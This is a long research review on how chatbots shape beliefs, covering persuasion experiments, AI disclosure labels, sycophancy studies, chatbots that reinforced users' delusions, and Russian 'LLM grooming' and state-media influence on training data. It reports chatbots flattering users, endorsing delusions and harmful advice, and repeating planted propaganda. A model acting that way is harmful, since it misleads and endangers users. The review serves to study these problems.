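Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's *Search or Chat?* (2026) reports a smaller experiment with newer technology. In it, 194 people listed arguments for and against a proposal, such as banning bottled water or requiring school uniforms. They researched it with either a search engine or a chatbot built on gpt-5-mini, then listed arguments again. Search users added 2.58 new arguments on average and chatbot users 2.77, a difference that could easily be chance. The two groups also showed the same quality of reasoning when explaining their own views. About two-thirds of each group didn't change their position.

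The study had fewer than 200 participants, 68% of them in South Africa. A sample that size could detect a moderate difference but not a small one. The study also counted any new argument as learning, whether or not it was true. Its topic, school uniforms, is an old debate on which both tools had plenty of sound material. A chatbot's weaknesses are more likely to matter with breaking news.

The main evidence on the other side comes from experiments by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, which Yu and Karatoprak Ersen describe. The 10,462 participants developed shallower knowledge from models' summaries than from web searches. After reading the summaries, they also wrote thinner advice, which other people were less likely to adopt. Someone can understand a subject poorly without believing anything false about it, and a test that asks people to rate statements as true or false won't measure this.

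How much people learn from a chatbot may depend on what they do with its answers. In *Learning Through Dialogue*, Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026) studied 397 conversations about political issues in the US and India. Fuller explanations from the chatbot were associated with gains in knowledge only when users did some thinking of their own in their messages. However, the chatbot had instructions to act as a tutor and not give final answers, and the study did not compare using it with reading the same news articles alone.

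### Mistakes that nobody planted

Few experiments have tested whether people believe the errors a chatbot makes without being told to. The trust experiments come close, but they mostly measured how accurate people thought an answer was, not what they believed about the subject afterwards.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) is one of the closer attempts to test whether chatbots change what people believe. It looked at people using a chatbot to search for answers, and separately analysed the cases where the chatbot's first answer was wrong. In those cases, people who trusted the chatbot more were less likely to end up with the right answer, and people who knew more about chatbots were more likely to. An extra unit on the trust measure multiplied the odds of being right by about 0.69, and an extra unit of chatbot literacy multiplied them by about 1.5. For someone with a 30% chance of being right,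 that would mean about 23% with one more unit of trust, or 39% with one more unit of literacy. The chatbot's warmth made no reliable difference. The results varied a great deal from question to question, so the directions of these relationships are more reliable than their exact sizes.

Such studies are scarce partly because they take a lot of work. Suppose 400 people each ask a chatbot five questions, and 5% of the answers contain an error that matters. The researchers have to grade 2,000 answers to find 100 errors, then ask each affected person about the specific error they saw. Researchers who plant errors can have as many as they like. But planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, and a participant who sees errors in half of all answers may grow more suspicious than an ordinary user would.

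The conspiracy experiments contain an overlooked piece of evidence on this. When the standard GPT-4o argued against a theory, 4.5% of its checkable claims were still false. With about 12.6 such claims in each conversation, that makes

12.6 × 4.5% ≈ 0.6

or a little over one false claim for every two conversations. Belief in the theory nevertheless fell by 12.9 points. So people's main belief became more accurate even though some of the supporting details were wrong. Nobody asked whether they also came to believe the wrong details. If they did, a measure of the main belief would record an improvement, and a count of false beliefs could record a loss. This model was also free to invent evidence, so an ordinary answer might contain fewer falsehoods.

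*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) reports a similar result in a setting without any instruction to deceive. Participants who received responses from a personalized bot moved towards the truth by an average of 0.35 on the study's scale, compared with 0.10 for those who didn't. A source can improve beliefs overall even if some of what it says is wrong.

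### A summary read in passing

People who see an AI summary above their search results may not have asked for it and may read nothing else. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults an imitation search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had the same twelve results: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a summary of about 100 words that covered only the benefits or only the harms.

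On a six-point scale, summaries of benefits made attitudes to the product or practice 0.38 points more favourable, and summaries of harms made them 0.40 points less favourable. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers spread out. If attitudes follow a bell curve, there is about a 57% chance that a random person who saw a summary of benefits has a more favourable attitude than a random person who saw no summary, compared with 50% if the summary had no effect.

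The effect was small. It came entirely from which information was selected and how prominently it was shown, since the summaries contained nothing that wasn't already on the page. Summaries of harms also reduced people's stated intention to consume the product and increased their support for restricting it, while summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either. Putting the summary at the top instead of in the middle strengthened its effect on attitudes, but this was clear only for summaries of harms.

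The researchers deliberately made the summaries one-sided, so the experiment doesn't show how much real summaries mislead people. It also didn't test whether people came to believe a factual error. An audit that counted only false claims would miss misleading omissions. For example, a person who reads that raw milk may protect children from asthma, but not that it can carry dangerous bacteria, has learned something supported by evidence and may still make a worse decision.

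Participants couldn't click on the results, but few people do so in practice. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked a link to a source cited in an AI Overview on just 1% of their visits to pages that had an overview. Telling participants to browse the page was probably less realistic, because many people searching at home would have scrolled past the summary.

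### From the experiment to ordinary life

The effects fade, at least for political opinions. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after a nine-minute conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. A 10-point shift would have shrunk to about 4 points, which is still a lot for one conversation.

There is almost no evidence about how long false beliefs last after a chatbot persuades people of them. Researchers can't ethically leave someone believing a conspiracy theory for a month to see whether the belief lasts, so they correct it the same day. A false belief about chemtrails might fade faster than an opinion about housing, because other people will contradict it. A wrong date or dose might last longer because nobody will correct it.

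Researchers also pay their participants, who agree to take part and must usually exchange a minimum number of messages. In real life, people can ignore a campaign's chatbot. Roughly,

average effect on everyone contacted = share who talk to it × immediate shift × share of the shift that lasts

If 2% of the people a campaign contacts have a proper conversation with a chatbot, and that conversation produces a 10-point shift of which 40% lasts, the average lasting shift among everyone contacted is 0.02 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.08 points. The 2% is invented, but any realistic figure would make the average much smaller than the headline effects. Real use also differs, since Zu found that political conversations with chatbots are mostly requests for practical help.

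This discount applies mainly to persuasion, since people who bring their own questions to a chatbot don't have to be drawn in. The experiments may even understate the effect on these people. The consent form in the conspiracy experiments, for example, warned that the information might not be accurate, and people using a chatbot at home get no such warning from a researcher.

Another common suspicion is that paid participants report whatever change they think the researchers want to see. The mock posts are evidence against this. If participants had only been trying to please the researchers, those who heard the case for a conspiracy theory should have changed their posts as readily as their ratings, and they mostly didn't. Some may still have been willing to change a rating to please the researchers, but not a public statement. Evidence about actions would help, and *Artificial intelligence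 can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) looked for it by having models try to persuade British participants to sign real petitions, including one from the Woodland Trust on protecting trees.

### Warnings and disclosure

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether this disclosure protects people from persuasion. In late July, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some saw no label, some saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and some saw the label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including one to hide its aim.

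Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points when the chatbot had no AI label and by 13.1 points when it had one. People learned nothing new from the label, since at least 98% of every group already knew they were talking to an AI. Showing people the AI's instructions cut the effect to 6.3 points. It also made them judge the campaign's methods more harshly, which gives campaigners a reason to avoid such disclosures or, if they are dishonest, to lie in them.

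A general warning about AI models can make a chatbot less persuasive, even without revealing that chatbot's instructions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that models make mistakes, may present information selectively, and can have instructions to persuade or manipulate. This warning, a few sentences long, reduced the change in political attitudes by about 48%. Also telling participants which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference, and trust in AI in general didn't fall significantly.

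*Just the Facts* seems to contradict both studies. When participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory, belief still fell by 9.1 points, against 10.9 without the notice. The notice may have weakened the effect modestly, but the data make it unlikely that the effect was halved. Perhaps people discount an argument about a policy more readily than evidence about a fact. If so, a warning would helpfully weaken spin more than sound corrections. Or perhaps the notice was too mild, because it disclosed the AI's purpose but no instruction to hide that purpose. None of the three studies compared accurate and inaccurate persuasion under the same warning, so we can't tell whether warnings make people more discerning or just harder to persuade.

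A warning about persuasion also has limited use against unintended errors, such as a wrong opening date for a bridge, because they involve no hidden aim to disclose. Telling a model to use only accurate claims may help more, although it can remove only the errors that the model can detect. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o could evidently detect many of them. When it was given that instruction and no longer had permission to invent evidence, the share of its claims supporting the theories that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

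## Chatbots that agree with their users

Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user sycophancy. In most persuasion experiments, researchers decide in advance what the chatbot will argue for, but a chatbot can also take its conclusion from the user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives the example of a user asking whether movies are getting longer "or is it just me?" The chatbot will probably agree, and just as readily if the question says "shorter". The models that gave up basic truths after appeals to friendship showed an extreme form of sycophancy.

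Agreement is often the right response, since many users are right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count agreement as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. This is fairly easy to judge when a user makes an arithmetic mistake, but much harder when a user describes only one side of a quarrel.

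### How human ratings reward agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that raters in post-training prefer answers that share their views, and the reward model passes this preference on to the main model. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views, and that both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

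Bhattacharjee and his co-authors, mostly at Meta, measured this preference in three large sets of human ratings. They subtracted the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points among crowdworkers, 8.6 points among visitors to the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 points in a five-country set designed to capture diverse values. Much of the preference was for answers that agreed with users who were right.

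The sets differed most when users made unjustified moral claims. In those cases, the preference for agreement was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, but the five-country raters slightly preferred disagreement. Whether human ratings favour flattery therefore depends on who does the rating and what they are asked to judge. Even justified agreement could cause problems, because if most users in the data are right, a model may learn to agree in general.

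Sycophancy is also hard to separate from qualities that people want. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people rate chatbots in written conversations. The chatbots they considered more sycophantic also tended to seem more empathetic. People disliked obvious attempts to please but liked enthusiasm, so a developer who trains a model to be warm may make it more sycophantic.

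### Growing surer without learning anything

A sycophantic chatbot can mislead people even when it doesn't hallucinate, by choosing which true statements to tell them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical day with two headlines. One reports a study that found no link between vaccines and autism, and the other reports a child's severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. If a user has doubts about the flu shot, a sycophantic chatbot mentions only the allergic reaction.

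Batista and Griffiths explain why this can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a claim is true and mentions it to a chatbot, which replies with three pieces of supporting evidence. The user takes each piece to be twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the claim should then be

0.5 × 2³ / (0.5 × 2³ + 0.5 × 1³) = 8/9 ≈ 89%

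The arithmetic is right, but it wrongly assumes that each confirmation was more likely if the claim was true. This chatbot looks for support for whatever the user suggests, so it would have produced three confirmations whether the claim was true or false. The 2s should therefore be 1s, and the probability should have stayed at 50%.

Suppose 100 people start out undecided, and half suggest to the chatbot that the claim is true while the other half suggest it is false. After the chatbot agrees with each person three times, 50 people are 89% sure of the right answer and 50 are 89% sure of the wrong one. On average, they still give the right answer a probability of 50%, but they are now badly calibrated, because they are 89% confident and right only half the time.

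Batista and Griffiths prove a more general version. A user starts with a probability p(h) for each hypothesis h and picks one to suggest, h\*, in proportion to those probabilities. The chatbot then draws an example, d, from those that would be typical if h\* were true. Averaged over all the hypotheses the user might suggest, the chance of getting a particular example is

Σ p(d | h\*) · p(h\*) = p(d)

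which is exactly how likely the user thought that example was beforehand. The user's average belief in h after seeing the example is therefore

Σ [p(d | h) · p(h) / p(d)] · p(d) = p(h)

where the sum is over all possible examples. The average hasn't moved, however many rounds follow. But each individual keeps seeing examples that fit their own hypothesis and becomes more certain of it. With an impartial source, the examples would come from the world instead, and wrong hypotheses would gradually lose out because they predict those examples less well.

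The argument holds only if the user mistakes the chatbot's agreement for independent evidence. A user who knew that the chatbot always agreed would ignore its confirmations. A user might instead know that it agrees automatically half the time and reports fairly the other half, and that fair reports support true claims two-thirds of the time and false ones one-third of the time. Each confirmation would then be only 1.25 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false, and three of them would raise the claim's probability from 50% to about 66%.

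Real users don't know how often a chatbot agrees automatically, so Chandra and colleagues simulated users who had to work it out during conversations of up to 100 rounds. Half of the users became at least 99% sure of a falsehood when they assumed the chatbot was impartial but it always flattered them and could invent evidence. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made this rarer, as did warning the users. Even with both measures, a sycophantic chatbot misled more users than an impartial one. Selected truths misled warned users more often than inventions did, probably because they are harder to detect. However, the simulated users learned about the world only from the chatbot, while real people can ask somebody else.

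### A game with three numbers

Batista and Griffiths tested the argument on people by adapting a classic psychology experiment. They told 557 participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, which was that all three were even. Participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all.

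Many people guess something narrower, such as "numbers that increase by 2". The sequence 8, 10, 12 fits both that guess and the true rule, so it doesn't help to separate them. The sequence 2, 8, 14 fits only the true rule. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences:

| Chatbot's instructions | Found the rule (%) | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Show random even numbers | 29.5 | −56.8 |
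| Contradict the participant's guess | 14.1 | −20.6 |
| Confirm the participant's guess | 8.4 | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9 | +5.4 |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot. Most of them still failed, but they became much less confident in their wrong guesses. In a fifth group, the chatbot was instructed to praise participants enthusiastically, and 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary chatbot. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter more than the praise.

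The experiment supports the argument about selected evidence better than it supports the claim that GPT-5.1 was trying to please participants. After 2, 4, 6, a sequence like 8, 10, 12 is an obvious continuation whatever the participant has guessed, and Batista and Griffiths list a tendency to continue a pattern among the possible causes. The game was also abstract, and participants had little reason to care about the answer.

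### Politics and quarrels

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 participants on subjects people care about. In the first, participants discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that challenged them, or an ordinary GPT-4o, while a control group talked about cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*).

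The effects were small. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that agreeable chatbots made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and increased certainty by 4.04 points, while disagreeable ones made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. The ordinary GPT-4o didn't significantly increase extremity. People who had talked to agreeable chatbots also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. A more extreme view on gun control isn't necessarily less accurate, but it is harder to defend becoming more certain after hearing only one side.

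Participants consistently preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. The Bayesian argument depends on users making this mistake. In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated facts from validation and found that one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on personal advice. It used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all chosen because the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. In an example described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top Reddit reply explained that visitors are meant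 to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

Cheng and colleagues then had 800 Americans discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On a scale from 1 to 7, those with the endorsing chatbot felt 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In related experiments with written scenarios, a reply had the same effect on participants' judgment whether they were told it came from a person or an AI.

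No group talked to a neutral chatbot, because people often read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people feel guilty, rather than from the endorsing one making them feel justified. Either way, people preferred the endorsing chatbot, so a company that trains its models on user satisfaction will reward endorsement.

### Delusions that chatbots reinforced

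A delusion is a fixed belief that a person keeps despite strong evidence against it. Chandra and colleagues recount the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks, Torres believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project, a support organization, documented almost 300 cases of people who became dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots.

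Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The chatbot described the user or the user's ideas as hugely important in 37.5% of its messages. More than 70% of its messages showed some sign of sycophancy, but that category includes summarizing what the user has just said, which is often harmless.

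The logs show that chatbots endorsed delusions, but not that they caused them. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose chatbot seemed to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice, but drugs had brought on his manic episode. Heavy chatbot use can be a symptom of psychosis as well as a cause. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who came to spend most evenings with a chatbot after doctors had diagnosed him with psychosis.

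Collections of cases also can't show how common the problem is. Moore and colleagues found many of their participants through a support group and news stories. Nobody knows how many similar users came to no harm, or how many were harmed and never came forward.

A study of patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center comes closer to giving a rate. It covered 215,712 people who had received mental health care, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Lee's *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (2026) reports that the researchers searched the records for mentions of AI, found 73 patients with a diagnosis of psychosis, and judged that chatbots had worsened the symptoms of 28. The chatbot had amplified existing distorted ideas in 18 of the 28, and seemed to have set off symptoms in only 3 who previously had none. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first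 episode of psychosis.

Those 28 patients are 0.013% of everyone treated, but 38% of the patients with psychosis whose records mention AI. Neither figure measures the risk to chatbot users. The lower one is probably too low even for these patients, because doctors often don't ask about chatbots. The higher one is inflated if doctors mainly record chatbot use when it looks like a problem.

### Agreeable friends and newspapers

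People also choose friends who take their side and newspapers that share their politics. If a chatbot replaces an equally agreeable friend, it may leave its user no worse informed. Search results can be one-sided too. Batista and Griffiths cite evidence that people type things like "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects", get results to match, and don't notice the slant.

The objection is fair, but it holds only if the alternatives to chatbots are just as agreeable. In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, human answers to general advice questions endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. However, the human answers came from Reddit users and professional advice columnists, and friends would presumably endorse the person's action more often than strangers do.

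A newspaper's slant is easier to allow for than a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users. The newspaper prints the same article for all its readers, many of whom know its politics, whereas a chatbot can support opposite conclusions for two users who both think it is impartial. Friends also know things the user didn't tell the chatbot, such as how the last quarrel started.

Chatbots may also change how much people turn to their friends. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, report five studies with 3,075 participants, one lasting three weeks. They conclude that sycophantic AI changes how people approach their closest relationships. If so, comparing a chatbot with the friends someone has today understates its effect, because those friends may have less influence later.

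### Whether newer models agree less

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it was too sycophantic. Some later models have improved, though not steadily. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of older and newer models on 589 excerpts from real chatbot conversations with 18 people who had experienced delusions. The models wrote the chatbot's next replies. The rate of delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be conscious, was 32% for GPT-4 Turbo, about 50% for its successor GPT-4o, and 16% for GPT-5.4. The rate of sycophancy rose from about 21% for GPT-4 Turbo to 36% for GPT-4o, then returned to about 21% for GPT-5.4.

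These rates are much higher than ordinary users should expect, because the researchers chose harmful conversations. They are more useful for comparing models. Across companies, sycophancy ranged from 9.9% for a small Qwen model to 37.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and neither newer nor larger models were reliably less sycophantic.

Short tests may also make chatbots look safer than they are in long conversations. When Moore and colleagues put 350 earlier messages before the test conversation, failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Personal information can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A chatbot that remembers its users may therefore agree with them more than the same model does in a test with no earlier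 messages or user profile.

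## How AI answers and their sources affect each other

A chatbot's answer depends on who is asking and on what other people have published. Doubtful material can get into an answer through training or through the pages a search finds, and some people now publish it so that chatbots will repeat it.

### Websites with hardly any readers

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, it started in April 2022, covers 49 countries, and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 66 per site per day. Yet the sites average fewer than 1,000 unique readers a month, according to the Romanian military's InfoRadar (2025).

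Some Russian propaganda may be intended for AI systems rather than human readers. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming". In early 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the pro-Russian Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time, according to a copy of NewsGuard's report in the AI Incident Database.

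Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure than NewsGuard. In April 2025, working from Britain and Switzerland, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each several times. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. They criticize NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get around safeguards, for not publishing all of its prompts, and for counting some answers that flagged the claim as disinformation. The two tests also covered different chatbots and stories, so it is hard to tell how much each difference contributed to the gap.

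Alyukov and colleagues think the failures come from "data voids", topics that reliable sources barely cover. Three of their questions concerned claims that major outlets had widely debunked, and none of the 96 answers to these cited Pravda. There were 14 Pravda citations in the 160 answers to NewsGuard's more specific questions, and 20 in the 160 answers to questions about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as particular laboratories in Armenia.

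That is good evidence that publishing in bulk doesn't overwhelm reliable coverage where it exists. It is weaker evidence against grooming, because a propagandist who understood data voids would deliberately write about obscure laboratories. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a void artificially. Only 4 of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link as support. The other 17 could have come from training data, other websites or guessing, and there is no way to tell which from the study.

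DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that links to the network's sites also appear among Wikipedia's sources and in the notes that X users add to correct posts. A chatbot that avoids the network's own sites could still pick up its claims from these more respectable sources.

### When reliable pages are scarce

The disinformation researcher Morgan Wack found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones, according to NPR. If so, one good page on a neglected subject may help more than another good page on a subject that many outlets cover.

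*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* reports evidence that fact-checks can help AI models reject false stories, based on 2,268 answers by four leading models about 63 fabricated stories. The models rejected the fabrications in 81% of answers and repeated them in 3%. The other 16% would have left a reader unable to tell whether the story was true. Models rejected 93% of the stories that a certified fact-checking organization had debunked, compared with 76% of the others.

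Fact-checks may not account for the whole 17-point gap. Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which other reliable outlets are also more likely to cover, so a model might have rejected many of these stories without a fact-check. But the models also repeated specific vocabulary from corrections published in time for training, which suggests that the corrections explain part of the gap. Corrections can also improve answers through search. Full Fact found that some chatbots gave corrected answers within days, often citing its new articles.

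The think tank FDD (2026) asked models about international conflicts, told them to cite sources, and found state-aligned media in 57% of the answers. It attributes this to the outlets' high output, global reach and free access. Its category includes Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency as well as Pravda, and an answer can cite such outlets without repeating a falsehood. The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources* gives a narrower figure, with Russian state-controlled outlets cited in nearly one in five answers about the war in Ukraine.

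In the experiment NPR ran with NewsGuard, AI answers generally cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search results linked to them. So chatbots may not have changed exposure to such sites very much for people who used to rely on search.

### Answers that change with the language

A government that controls what newspapers print can influence language models without trying to. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for passages that overlapped with articles scripted by the Chinese government or distributed on an official propaganda app. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only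 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of the matching documents.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers gave an open model, Llama 2 13B, additional pretraining on different sets of Chinese documents. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The original model described China as an autocracy, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democracy. Other Chinese news and ordinary web text also made the answers more favourable, but less so, which suggests that the scripting had an effect beyond that of training on Chinese text. Llama 2 had previously been trained on relatively little Chinese, so the same articles might change a commercial model's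 answers less.

Waight and colleagues also had nine people compare GPT-3.5's answers to questions asked in Chinese and in English, with both answers translated into one language. The nine people judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance.

The researchers then looked at 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its main language. When a country's press was less free, models tended to describe its government more favourably in that language than in English. Other differences between the countries might explain this. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the test on current models and found the same pattern, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

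A favourable answer needn't contain anything false. Whether it leaves readers worse informed depends on what they would otherwise have read. Someone in China might otherwise read the state press itself, so the chatbot could still be an improvement. A Chinese speaker in Canada has access to a free press, so the chatbot may expose them to a slant they would otherwise have avoided.

### Fewer visits to the sources

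AI answers also affect the websites they draw on. In Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed Google's AI Overviews, while another group saw Google as usual. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who saw it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, and people for whom the extension removed it clicked on 0.61. The reduction is

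(0.61 − 0.38) / 0.61 ≈ 38%

A later analysis by Agarwal and Sen puts the figure at 39.8%. Overviews appeared in about 42% of searches, and websites lost about 0.23 clicks each time, so the average loss across all searches was about 0.42 × 0.23 ≈ 0.10 clicks, or one click for every ten searches. People didn't search more often to compensate, and they didn't report that Overviews made information easier to find. The random assignment makes this strong evidence of cause and effect, although everyone in the study was a paid volunteer using Chrome on a desktop computer.

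The evidence on Wikipedia is less settled. The February 2026 draft of *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) found a fall of about 15% in traffic to English Wikipedia, a figure journalists and researchers often cite. The draft compared English articles with the same articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, before and after Google introduced AI Overviews in the US. The revised version counts only visits from search engines, uses German and French for comparison, and finds a fall of 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French, or about 100 million visits a month.

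Compared with Japanese, the fall is still 16.5%, so the result depends heavily on the comparison language. The researchers consider Japanese a poorer match because its readership differs more and they could follow it for less time. The estimate of about 5% therefore seems more reliable, and the similar results from German and French support it.

A 5% fall for Wikipedia is compatible with a 38% fall in clicks when an Overview appears, because many of Wikipedia's visitors never see one. Suppose that 40% of English Wikipedia's search visits come from the US (an invented figure), and that Overviews appear on between 18% and 42% of the searches behind them. The expected loss is then between

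0.40 × 0.18 × 38% ≈ 2.7% and 0.40 × 0.42 × 38% ≈ 6.4%

### From lost visits to lost reporting

Clicks have measurably fallen, but the claim that this will reduce reliable reporting is conjecture. It would do so only if the lost visits cost publishers money that they couldn't recover elsewhere. Xu and colleagues found advertising on at least half of the pages that Overviews cited, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a thousand page views bring in about $9 to $31. A local newspaper that lost 100,000 visits a month would lose roughly $900 to $3,100, plus any subscriptions those visitors might have bought. Licensing payments from AI companies could make up for some of this, though small publishers have little bargaining power.

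Publishers would also have to respond by cutting reporting rather than, say, marketing, and the reporting they cut would have to be something nobody else provides. Losing the only reporter at a town council would create a data void, while having one fewer account of a football match that twenty outlets covered would hardly affect what a chatbot can find.

Wikipedia has no advertising income to lose, but its volunteers may write less if fewer people read their work. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier research linking contributors' motivation to the size of their audience. They didn't measure whether anyone stopped contributing because of AI Overviews.

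Reliable text could also become scarcer for chatbots without any fall in reporting. Suppose that 80 of the 100 freely available pages on a subject are reliable, and that publishers put half of the reliable ones behind a paywall or block AI companies from using them. The reliable share of available pages would fall from 80% to 67% (40 of 60). Waight and colleagues point out that state-owned outlets often have no paywall and haven't faced the same financial pressure as the press in democracies, so they have less reason to restrict access. Chatbots would then rely more on state media even if governments published nothing extra.

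### AI-written text as training data

Models now write some of the text on the web, and later models may train on it. There is direct evidence that some online propaganda is AI-written. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a Russia-linked site that began using AI, and PsyPost reports that the site was able to publish more without becoming less credible. Macko, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Beyond Speculation*, measured a growing presence of AI-written text in disinformation in several languages. It is much less clear how much AI-written text ends up in the training data of leading models, because outsiders don't know exactly what those models train on.

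Each generation of models might slightly favour common views over rare ones and pass this preference on to the next. The temperature setting is one way this could happen. Suppose that 60% of what people write on a question supports view A, 30% supports B and 10% supports C. A model learns these shares exactly but writes at a temperature of 0.8, which raises each share to the power 1/0.8 = 1.25 and rescales. Its text is then 65.5% A, 27.5% B and 7.0% C.

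If the next model trains only on that text and writes at the same temperature, the shares become even more unequal. The table shows how often view C appears in each generation's text, both in this case and when half of the training text always comes from people whose views haven't changed.

| Generation | C, trained only on the previous model's text (%) | C, half of the text from people (%) |
|---|---|---|
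| 1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 4.7 |

In the first case, view C almost disappears. In the second, it levels off at about 4.6%, so a steady supply of human writing prevents the collapse but doesn't fully restore the original share. Both cases assume that every model trains on its predecessor's unfiltered text, but developers select their data, and post-training can make a model present minority views more often. The second case could also be too optimistic, because people who read mostly A might start writing more of it. The arithmetic doesn't show that real models are narrowing in this way.

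### Many people asking the same few systems

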